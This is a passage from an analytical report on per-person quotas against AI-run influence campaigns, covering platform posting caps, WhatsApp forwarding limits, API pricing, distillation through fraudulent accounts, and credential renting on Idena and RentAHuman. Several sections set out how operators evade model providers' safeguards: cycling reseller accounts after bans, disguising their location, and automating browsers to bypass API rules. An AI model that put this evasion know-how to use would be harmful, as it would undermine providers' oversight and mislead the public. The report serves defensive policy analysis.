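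The cap would hardly constrain an operator running a fake crowd, because personas that each post ten times a day stay well below the limit of 50. The operator has a reason to keep each persona's output below that limit anyway, because few real people post that often.

X does not appear to have published any measure of the cap's effect on spam. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports that X removed the accounts two months after the change. One user welcomed the news but still saw "a bunch of these automated replies". If none of the 42,000 accounts was paying, the cap would have allowed them 10.5 million posts and replies a day together. The cap may still have reduced posting by the most active accounts, but nobody has shown that it did.

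### Human checks for suspicious accounts

In October 2026 X added a test for accounts whose behaviour looks automated. Users have to submit a selfie video or unlock their phone with their face or fingerprint, and X plans to accept waving at the camera as well. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that, according to various reports, the platform's bot problem has worsened since Elon Musk bought it.

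Reddit had announced a similar check in March. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the check would apply in "rare" cases to accounts that seem "fishy", and that Reddit might restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Huffman wants "to confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", according to a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit therefore prefers outside tools that have no access to a user's Reddit name and don't give Reddit the user's real name, as Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* explains.

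As reported, neither check compares one user with another. A phone's face scan confirms that the phone's owner is present. This slows automated account farms, since a person has to respond to each prompt, but one owner could still pass the scan for 50 accounts in an afternoon. World ID, which Reddit is considering, could detect duplicates, but only if Reddit used it to count each person's accounts as well as to confirm that the person exists.

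Both platforms also test an account only after they suspect it, so a persona that behaves like an ordinary member may never face the check. Platforms can also mistakenly suspect real users. In March 2026, a bug in a new X spam filter falsely flagged real accounts for about 12 hours, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that X reinstated 99% of them. A quick human check is kinder to such users than a suspension followed by an appeal.

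Reddit has published more figures than X. Its systems block up to 23 million spam views a day and cancel nearly two million fake votes, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*. Reddit also reported a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, says this fall was over a year, but Chen (2026), in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, says the comparison was with the previous three months. Reddit had also introduced new AI detection, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the human checks.

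### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

In 2018 WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, restricted how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. The limit was five in India, and WhatsApp later applied it worldwide. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, it cut the limit to one for "highly forwarded" messages, which people had already forwarded more than five times.

WhatsApp said the earlier limit reduced forwards by 25% and the later one reduced highly forwarded messages by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Some of the second drop would have happened even if just as many people had chosen to pass these messages on. If everyone who used to forward such a message to five chats now sent it to one, forwards would fall by 80%.

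Neither figure shows how many of the missing messages were false, because WhatsApp encrypts its chats and outsiders can't read them. The limits also apply to each act of forwarding, so a user can send the same message to five more chats. Those chats can be groups, which held up to 256 people at the time, so forwarding a message to five full groups could reach 1,275 others.

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues tested the five-chat limit in a simulation. They collected data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around the elections of 2018 and 2019, and linked any two groups that shared a member. The Indian network was by far the largest, with 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users.

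In their model, a message starts with one random user. Anyone who shares it can send it to a limited number of groups, and every member of those groups then has some chance of sharing it in turn. The team compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. With a 10% chance of sharing, the message reached the whole network within 60 rounds under all three limits. The lower limits slowed it down, by a factor of ten according to the paper's results and by up to a hundred according to its conclusion.

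The model's design is part of the reason the limit only delays a message. People in the basic version never lose interest, so everyone eventually gets the message, whatever the limit. The team therefore also tested messages that die out after a while. Under the five-chat limit, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of all users.

The usefulness of a delay depends on how fast people pass messages on. When the researchers used the timing of real posts, a message could reach 60% of Indian users within 200 minutes. In Indonesia it took more than two weeks for 80% of users to pass a message on. About 80% of the images the team tracked had disappeared within two days, so in a slow network many hoaxes would disappear before they spread widely. In a fast network, the limit might give fact-checkers only a few more hours.

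After Brazil's education minister accused universities of debauchery in 2019, the circulation of old and misleading pictures of naked students rose by 950% within 24 hours, even though the five-chat limit was already in force (Poynter, 2019). Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, said the team had not expected public political groups to be so closely connected.

De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest temporarily restricting forwarding for suspect users and content, especially before elections. WhatsApp would first need a way to recognise suspect content in encrypted chats.

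### Breadth and depth

A cap on forwarding can also change how accurate messages are when people receive them. *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth of social networks* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2022) distinguishes a message's breadth, the number of people each user sends it to, from its depth, the number of times people relay it. At each relay, someone can distort the message, by mistake or on purpose.

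A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose that the first sender tells the truth, and that each relay has a 10% chance of turning a true message false or a false one true. After t relays, the probability that the message is correct is

(1 + 0.8ᵗ) ÷ 2

which is 90% after one relay, 66% after five and 55% after ten. Most people in a growing chain are near the end of it, where the message is least reliable.

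| Each person forwards to | Maximum relays | People reached | Share who get a correct message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 12.2 million | 56% |
| 2 people | 10 | 2,046 | 57% |
| 5 people | 3 | 155 | 77% |

Cutting the breadth from five to two barely improves accuracy here, while cutting the depth from ten to three improves it a lot. Jackson and his co-authors recommend that platforms cap depth if they can, and otherwise cap breadth. WhatsApp's 2020 rule does some of both by reducing the breadth after a message has been forwarded enough times in succession.

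The argument holds only for messages that start out true. If an operator sends a lie directly to thousands of people, the short chain delivers it intact.

### Limits that depend on the recipient

WhatsApp's newer limits consider how recipients respond. In October 2025 Meta confirmed that it would test a monthly cap on messages to people who have not replied, according to 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp to restrict how many messages users can send without replies*. If someone sends three messages to a person they met at a conference, all three count toward the cap unless that person answers. WhatsApp didn't disclose the cap but said average users would not normally reach it (heise online's *WhatsApp fights spam*). It was also developing a form to request an exception, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.31.5*.

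The cap restrains crude spam better than it restrains the personas that make AI campaigns new. A program that sends 10,000 people the same advertisement will get few replies and soon run out of messages, while a language model that opens with a friendly question about the recipient's home town may get enough replies to keep sending.

WhatsApp used to limit business messages by phone number, so a company with ten numbers had ten allowances. On 7 October 2025 it switched to one allowance for a business's whole portfolio of numbers, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Changes to WhatsApp messaging limits*. A new portfolio's allowance starts at 250 and can rise in steps to 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and then no limit, if the business sends good-quality messages and uses at least half of its allowance in a week. The change resembles a move from per-account to per-person limits, but an operator who can register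 several businesses still gets several allowances, and can behave well until those allowances grow.

Meta also limits how many marketing messages each WhatsApp user receives from all businesses combined. The limit varies with how often the person has been reading such messages and how full their inbox is. Because it applies to the recipient, an operator can't exceed it by splitting a campaign among many fake businesses.

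| Limit | What WhatsApp or X counts by | Would more accounts raise an operator's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and replies on X | Account | Yes |
| Forwards on WhatsApp | Act of forwarding | Yes, and so would forwarding again |
| WhatsApp messages without a reply | Sender | Yes |
| Messages sent by a business | Business portfolio | Only if they belong to separate portfolios |
| Marketing messages received | Recipient | No, once the recipient's limit is full |

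Under the recipient's limit, a thousand fake senders could fill all five places and crowd out honest senders, so WhatsApp still has to decide which messages should get a place. A public feed has the same problem on a larger scale, because a reader sees only a few of the posts that could appear in it.

### A few people do most of the posting

Most people would never notice a posting cap. Social Media Today reports, without giving a source, that 80% of X users never post. A cap affects only the small group who post the most, and how much it changes the conversation depends on how low it is.

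Suppose a forum has 1,000 members. On a typical day, 800 of them are silent, 190 post once and ten post 100 times each. The ten heavy posters write 1,000 of the 1,190 posts, or 84%. A cap of 50 posts a day per member reduces their share only to 72%, but a cap of five reduces it to 21%, and the other 990 members can still post as much as before.

False news on Twitter (now X) was even more concentrated. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched accounts to 664,391 registered American voters and tracked what they shared during the 2020 presidential election. About 0.3% of them (2,107 people) shared 80% of the panel's fake news. These "supersharers" reached 5.2% of the registered voters on the platform.

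They were real people whose activity did not look automated, and they seem to have retweeted repeatedly by hand. Bot searches and identity checks would miss such people, but a low enough per-person cap would restrain them. X's cap may not be low enough. Someone can share 40 false stories a day without exceeding it, and X's help page does not make clear whether reposts count toward it.

A small number of people can also send a large share of the invitations to groups. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook staff studied how the "Stop the Steal" groups, which disputed the election result, had grown so fast. Their internal report, which BuzzFeed News published that April, found that 67% of people who joined had come through an invitation, and that 0.3% of the inviters had sent 30% of the invitations.

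A cap on invitations would have sharply restricted those few people. But even if it had blocked every invitation they sent, the other 70% would have remained. Facebook's staff also found that inviters tended to be connected to one another, so some might have divided the work among friends, each a real person within the limit.

### Heavy users with good reasons

Some people and organisations post a lot because their work requires it. A reporter covering a trial may post every few minutes, and a fire service may need to update residents all night during a flood. Organisers of a march have to tell people when the route changes. A railway company answering stranded passengers could send 200 replies in a morning.

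Short epochs make this worse. X doesn't specify whether it divides its 50 posts evenly among the half hours of the day. If it does, an unpaid account gets about one original post every 30 minutes, which would be far too few for someone reporting a fire, though ample on a quiet day.

X sells exemptions from its cap for three dollars a month. A newspaper or a railway can easily afford that, but anyone who wants to flood the platform can buy an exemption too, and the policy favours people who can pay over those who can't. Engadget reports that some users unhappy with the cap expected it to drive people away.

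A platform could instead grant exemptions for a purpose, after checking that the applicant is a fire service or a reporter. It would then have to decide who counts as a reporter, which would let the platform, or a government that pressures it, favour sympathetic accounts. Exempt accounts would also be more attractive to steal. On a forum that allows members five posts a day, one hijacked account with X's old daily limit of 2,400 could publish as many posts as 480 ordinary members.

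Smaller exemptions would limit the damage. If the forum gave reporters 50 posts a day instead of removing their cap, a stolen account could post only as much as ten ordinary ones. A fire service could have a larger allowance that expires when the emergency ends.

Per-person limits are also hard to apply to institutions, such as a fire service. The forum could let six press officers pool their personal quotas in one official account, which would give the account 30 posts a day. But it would then be hard to refuse the same arrangement to six strangers who had rented their quotas to an operator.

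### Comments to public bodies

Per-person limits seem to suit public consultations better than social networks. Few people need to comment on the same proposal 50 times, and officials often treat the number of comments as a sign of public feeling.

Most of the 22 million comments that the Federal Communications Commission received on net neutrality in 2017 were fake. One college student sent millions. Companies that collect leads for marketers submitted millions more in the names of real people, and New York's attorney general later fined them. If the commission had accepted only one comment per personhood credential, the student could have sent only one. The companies could not have commented in other people's names, because knowing a person's name would not have let them use that person's credential.

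AI-written campaigns have since reached much smaller bodies. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the platform's owner. The regulator's board rejected the plan 7 to 5, as reported in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

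When the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not written the messages and knew nothing about them, according to a statement from advocacy groups in CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general, LA district attorney to investigate* (2026). State lawmakers have also asked for an investigation. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes similar concerns about emails to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator.

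Three denials in a small sample show that something went wrong, but not how many of the 20,000 comments were false. It is also unclear whether the comments changed any board member's vote.

A rule of one comment per name would not have helped in Los Angeles if each comment carried a different resident's name. The regulator would have needed proof that each resident had agreed to send the comment. A credential could supply that proof, but only for residents who have one.

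Checking a random sample is a cheaper alternative. If 10% of the comments are false, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one, provided the people contacted answer truthfully. The regulator could then look more closely before the vote. Sampling doesn't remove the false comments, but officials would know not to rely on the total.

Neither method deals with a campaign whose supporters have all agreed to take part. Suppose 20,000 real residents each press a button, and an AI program writes a different letter for each of them. An official may fairly conclude that 20,000 people oppose the plan, at least enough to press a button, but could also wrongly assume that each person had thought of their own argument. That mistake was easy to avoid when campaigns sent identical form letters.

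The scope of the quota also matters. Planning Magazine describes a British AI service that lets someone register an objection, for example to housing projects, and then sends it to every project under review. With 300 projects open, one person could send 300 objections without exceeding a limit of one per project. A limit of, say, ten objections a year across all projects would stop this, but someone living beside a large development area might use up all ten before the application next door came up.

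## Limits on API calls

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program use another company's service without a person clicking through a website. An AI-run campaign may get its text through the API of a model provider such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and publish it through the API of a social platform. Either company could set a quota for each person, but their current limits are not set per person.

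### Posting through a platform's API

X charges $0.015 for each post made by a program, or $0.20 if the post contains a link. Customers buy credits in advance, and X blocks their requests when they run out of credits or reach a spending limit they have set.

X also limits how fast programs can post, and paying more does not raise these limits. OpenTweet, which sells a scheduling tool, quotes X's documentation as allowing each user 100 requests every 15 minutes and each app 10,000 requests a day. A program that exceeds a limit gets errors until the window resets. Another guide from X gives different figures and states that X counts a user's posts through all apps together.

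These limits used to be much tighter for people who paid nothing. In January 2025, X's *Rate limits* listed a limit of 17 posts a day per user and per app for free customers, so an operator who wanted 100,000 posts a day would have needed 5,883 apps. X also sold flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000 but has since replaced them with payment per use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Ten apps could now publish the same 100,000 posts for $1,500, or $20,000 if every post had a link. The higher price mainly affects campaigns that send readers to a website, because a fake crowd doesn't need links.

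X's developer rules forbid making duplicate apps to get around limits. They also require automated accounts to carry a label and name a human-managed account that is responsible for them. AI-written replies need X's prior approval and may go only to users who engaged first. But the rules don't cap how many bots one human-managed account can be responsible for.

An operator of fake personas can't follow these rules, because the label would give the personas away. The operator can instead have a program control an ordinary web browser, though X permanently suspends accounts it catches doing this. This method bypasses the API's prices and counters, so they mostly constrain developers who obey the rules.

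### Buying text from a model provider

Model providers count requests and tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They usually charge separately for input and output tokens. OpenAI sets its limits for each organisation and project, not for each user, and approves a monthly maximum for each organisation. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, requests per minute and tokens per minute are separate limits, so a customer can reach one while staying below the other.

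Counting by organisation suits companies that build products on a model. A tutoring company may send questions from 10,000 students through one account, which OpenAI counts as a single customer. To give each student a quota, the provider would need each student's requests to include proof of a separate credential. If it exempted such companies instead, an operator could register one to avoid the limit. Exa's free trial, which keeps one counter per World ID, shows that an API company can count people, but companies that resell its service would have to cooperate for it to count their users.

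### The cost of 100,000 replies a day

Suppose an operator wants 100,000 short replies a day. For each one, the model reads 500 tokens (the post it is answering, a description of the persona and some instructions) and writes 60 tokens, or about 45 words. That makes 50 million tokens of input and 6 million of output a day.

In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These prices matched those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and were half those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The last row of the table assumes that the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each reply and that the provider charges for them as output.

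| Daily cost | Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $100 | $200 |
| Output | $60 | $120 |
| Total | $160 | $320 |
| Total with reasoning | $460 | $920 |

At $160, a reply costs about a sixth of a cent. Publishing it through X's API would cost nine times as much.

The speed limits are not an obstacle either. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of several models sharing an allowance of 3.5 million tokens per minute. An organisation with that allowance could process all 56 million tokens in 16 minutes. Spread over 24 hours, the same work would need only about 39,000 tokens per minute, or roughly 1% of the allowance.

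The operator would also need to send about 70 requests a minute if each produced one reply, but one request can produce several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to the Russian network Rybar who got seven tweets from a single prompt. At seven replies per request, ten requests a minute would be enough.

A provider could set a much lower quota, but it would restrict honest customers first. A programmer whose AI agent reads 50 files of 20,000 tokens each uses a million tokens, enough for nearly 1,800 of the operator's replies. Limiting each person to 100 replies a day would require a daily quota of 56,000 tokens, which the programmer's agent would use up before it finished reading its third file.

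### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

The best evidence of people evading model providers' limits on a large scale comes from the copying of AI models, not from influence campaigns. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from distilling Claude and does not sell Claude in China.

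Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The overall average was about 670 exchanges per account, but Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so its average must have been more than 3,400.

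The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests, which made it harder to notice. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It describes a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations" and says the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

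These accounts come from one side of a dispute. When the White House made the same charge in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic describes some specific evidence, though, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

If the figures are right, a limit on each account did little to restrain customers who could keep getting accounts. The same would be true of influence operators, who need far less text. Spread over 24,000 accounts, 100,000 replies a day is about four per account. The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for traffic on the scale of a large company. An account posting four replies a day would match neither pattern.

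Anthropic's other clue, variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, might work better. An operator who gives every persona the same instructions would leave a similar but fainter pattern. But most operators would have no reason to spread their requests so widely, because one ordinary paying account can produce all the text they need. They would need more accounts mainly to replace any that a provider banned.

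### Resold access

A reseller also hides its customers from the provider, which sees the reseller's account instead. The agencies note that some intermediaries automatically obscure information about their users. Banning the reseller's account may cut off an influence operator along with several harmless customers, but they can all continue through the reseller's next account.

A personhood credential would make this business more expensive. If each person could open only one account, a reseller with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people, though some might willingly sell access they don't use. But every route to the model would need the same check. The reseller networks that Anthropic found also used cloud companies that offer Claude, and a reseller would move to whichever provider had the weakest check.

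Anthropic has since strengthened its verification of educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. This should make it harder to pose as a university or a new company. But the announcement doesn't mention a limit of one account per person, and a real start-up founder could still open other accounts.

### Models without a counter

An operator can avoid providers altogether by downloading a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that this lets other organisations host and modify the models themselves. When an operator runs a model on its own computers, no company counts tokens or checks who is using the model.

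Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. He took the leading open-weight model's score on an index of AI benchmarks and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because companies may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and put the average gap since January at four months.

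Few people could run the leading model at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would need 1.5 terabytes of memory. An operator without such hardware could rent the model from a hosting company, which can set quotas and keep logs like any other provider.

Short political comments do not require the leading model. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that influence teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this. DeepSeek released R1's weights in early 2025, so a quota on the newest closed models would not have affected such work.

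Copying may also have helped the open-weight models catch up. The American agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. If the agencies are right, accounts that evaded Anthropic's limits contributed to a model that anyone with enough hardware can use without limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued that the abilities of copied models may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection might slow the next model, but people could still use the ones they have already downloaded.

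### What providers learn from their customers

A provider can still refuse requests, ban accounts and read what its customers ask for. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. The model refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

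The refusal therefore didn't stop the campaign, but OpenAI learned a lot about the wider effort from the user's requests. According to one document, 300 people in a single province worked on influence operations. According to another, a unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. These figures come from the user, but they suggest that the operation wasn't short of text.

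The seven tweets from the Rybar-linked user also suggest that text was not the scarce resource. Six appeared on different X accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers got 57.

OpenAI banned two more groups from China in June 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that one group requested comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other often specified how many short comments it wanted. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so both groups disguised their location. Most of the posts received little or no response.

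Investigators can also use logs to find material that no AI model wrote. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with social media posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One of the ChatGPT users had also ordered logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries. OpenAI could ban the users, but only other companies could close the website or the channels.

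Such reports cover only operators who used OpenAI's models. OpenAI says China's strategy emphasises locally run models, and it could not explain why the groups it banned in June had chosen ChatGPT. As downloadable models improve, careful operators have less reason to leave a record with an American company, so the reports may increasingly describe careless operators.

Banned users can also return with new accounts, as the resellers did at Anthropic. A personhood credential might help providers more here than a quota would, because a lasting nullifier would make a ban permanent. The banned person would then have to use another provider, download a model or borrow someone else's credential.

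## People who rent out their quota

Even if a forum admits only people with genuine, unique credentials, one operator can still post through dozens of members by renting their credentials. Each of these members is a real person with a single credential, and the posts made with it stay within the daily quota. The forum's count of people is correct, but it doesn't show who decided what to write.

Stricter identity checks don't stop people from renting out their quota, and they may make renting more attractive, because a real person's unused allowance becomes more valuable when fake accounts are scarce.

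Renting out a quota looks the same to a site as letting one's own AI program post. With a tool such as World's AgentKit, renting might only require approving somebody else's agent instead of one's own.

A person can also rent out their quota by posting whatever text the operator sends. This is harder to prevent than handing over a credential, because the credential stays with its owner.

### What an unused quota is worth

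People can rent out most of their quota without posting any less themselves. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, each with a quota of five posts a day. If members post once every two days on average, they write 500 of the 5,000 posts allowed each day. If 50 of them rent out only their unused quota, an operator gets 225 posts a day, or 31% of the new daily total of 725.

The price therefore depends mostly on how much effort lending takes, the risk of being banned or robbed, and whether people feel it is wrong, as many would. But if a million people hold credentials and the operator needs only 1,000, the price depends on the 1,000 who ask for the least. They are likely to be poor, indifferent to the subject or unaware of what they are lending.

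Handing over a credential is riskier the more things it can do. Few people would accept five dollars for one that also opened their bank account, but they would more easily part with one that only worked on a single forum. Someone who keeps the credential and posts the operator's text from their own phone takes little of this risk.

### Idena's timed tests

The fullest record of renting comes from Idena, the blockchain project that tested all its participants at the same moment. It launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one equal reward. Ohlhaver and colleagues followed it until May 2022. Of the three, Mikhail Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Paula Berman hold its tokens. Puja Ohlhaver holds none and received no payment for the paper. Nikulin's and Berman's ties to the project gave the team access to private messages from the people who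 ran the pools. The findings are unflattering to Idena, but insiders chose which of its problems to explain and how.

The tests took place every one to three weeks. Participants had two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other participants. Each puzzle was a set of photographs that told a story in one arrangement and made no sense in another. Newcomers needed an invitation and could vote only after passing two tests. Bots did not manage to create accounts during the period studied. The team had only anecdotal evidence, but thought that an unusually quick person might keep two accounts, or very rarely three.

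Idena also tried to stop people from selling accounts. It locked 20% of each account's rewards as a stake. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the stake, but doing so closed the account. A seller could keep a copy of the key, take the buyer's money and then withdraw the stake, leaving the buyer with nothing. Buyers also had to keep passing the tests. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, these measures discouraged sales.

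Operators responded by hiring people to take the tests. According to the paper, the usual reward was $2 to $14 per account per epoch for about half an hour of work, although it ranged from $1.60 to $98 between January 2020 and May 2022. An operator who paid the median Indonesian wage, which the paper estimates at 72 cents an hour, would have spent 36 cents per account and kept at least $1.64 of the usual reward. One Indonesian operator claimed more than 1,400 paid accounts, which at that margin would have earned about $2,300 per epoch before other costs.

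Some participants never saw their own keys because operators gave them modified versions of Idena's software that hid the keys. The notes for one version list a change to "remove dangerous buttons". These people did not know they had an identity to lend, so they were not weighing the risk of lending it.

### How the pools came to light

Idena's public ledger revealed the operators because groups of accounts sent their rewards to the same address at the same moment. The money then went to cryptocurrency exchanges and never came back. This pattern suggested that one person held all the keys. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 paid people. Idena began displaying warnings during the tests, but they had little effect.

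In March 2021 Idena decided to make the pools visible by letting an operator run one computer for a whole group of accounts without their keys, provided the group had only one vote. The pools became visible, but also cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. Every pool showed signs that the operator still held the members' keys, such as accounts that joined or closed one right after another and passed their earnings to the operator. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner. Counting those pools together left 23 entities, which held at least 40% of Idena's accounts by May 2022. They were less than 0.6% of the entities on the network but controlled about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled 19% of the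 accounts.

The rule of one vote per pool made a large difference to who held power, as the figures for 7 May 2022 show. The row for small pools is the remainder after subtracting the other two rows.

| | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with their own account | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

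The operators controlled the money but not the votes. They could have regained the votes by dissolving their pools and waiting three epochs, but the researchers saw none of them do so.

Shared keys do not prove exploitation, since some people may have knowingly paid an operator to manage their accounts. The team considers this unlikely. Nobody seems to have advertised such a service or complained about a bad one, while Russian and Indonesian operators who controlled about 14% of the accounts openly said they paid people to take the tests. These admissions are stronger evidence than the lack of advertisements or complaints. The 40% figure is therefore a fairly solid estimate of how many accounts someone else controlled, but a weaker estimate of how many people misunderstood the deal.

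Operators on Idena could pay the people whose accounts they controlled out of the rewards those accounts earned. A forum that pays its members nothing would not provide that income. Idena shows that people will lend an identity for little money, but renting might be much less common where operators have to find the money elsewhere.

### Sales of World IDs

World, which scans irises, has had a similar problem with outright sales. In May 2023 CoinDesk reported that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering verified World accounts, with credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. A Blockworks article that July mentioned an alleged price of $30. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite both reports as allegations, and it is unclear how many accounts were sold.

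If the $30 price is accurate, a World ID cost about 115 times as much as an average American phone verification in the Cambridge index. The iris scan made an extra identity much more expensive, but people could still buy one. Buyers may also have been paying partly for the cryptocurrency that World gave its users, since whoever controlled the account could collect it.

### Hiring people through RentAHuman

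AI agents can now recruit people by themselves. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is a marketplace where agents and people post paid tasks for human workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 listings public on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for programs instead of the website. A person can use those channels too, so the share that AI agents posted on their own initiative is unknown.

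Eight listings involved account fraud, mostly asking workers to open accounts for somebody else. The median offer was $13 per worker, and one listing had room for 100 workers. Five listings were for actions on social media, such as following a page or leaving a comment, at a median of $1. The owner of the largest was offering $500 for 500 followers. Bot-detection software would have trouble catching these followers because they are real people.

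These are asking prices, and few of the deals seem to have gone through. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share of places filled at 0.8%, but their count of 295 filled places out of 12,049 gives 2.4%. There were enough willing workers, since the listings drew tens of thousands of applications, including 87 for a single job setting up email and phone accounts.

The fill rate may also miss unpaid work. One of the researchers applied for a social media task, followed the Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid, but had already gained a follower.

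By the end of May, the marketplace had grown. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. More than half, 404, were marked as cancelled. About 24% of all the listings required workers to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account, and 16% required a public post. These requirements can serve ordinary advertising or prove that someone did the work, so the percentages do not measure manipulation.

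People sold such services long before AI agents could order them. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on the site Freelancer.com involved abuse such as opening accounts, solving CAPTCHAs or manipulating social media. Now a program can write the offer, choose among the applicants and check their screenshots, so an operator who wants 500 people no longer needs staff to manage them.

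### China's limits on playing time

Outside politics, China's per-person limit on gaming by minors has also produced a rental market for adults' accounts. From November 2019, Chinese game companies had to restrict players under 18 to an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays. In September 2021 the government reduced this to 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only. The companies identify minors through real-name registration. Adults have no limit, so they lose no playing time if they lend out their accounts when they are not playing.

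After the 2021 rule, people could rent an account for *Honor of Kings*, a popular mobile game from the Chinese company Tencent, for as little as 33 yuan (about $5) for two hours, according to Kotaku Australia. KrASIA's *Game account rental businesses prosper under 3-hour playtime restrictions for minors* reports that Tencent sued or sent letters to more than 20 platforms that traded accounts.

The best-known study of China's playtime limits found no fall in heavy play. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), mainly tested the 2019 rule, not the stricter 2021 rule. They used records of seven billion hours of play from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. They counted an account as heavy if it was active for more than four hours a day on six days of a week. The share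 of heavy accounts rose from 0.77% in the 11 weeks before the 2019 rule to 0.88% in the 11 weeks after. The rise was below the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful change, and several countries without a new limit had larger rises. An additional check of the 2021 rule also found no fall.

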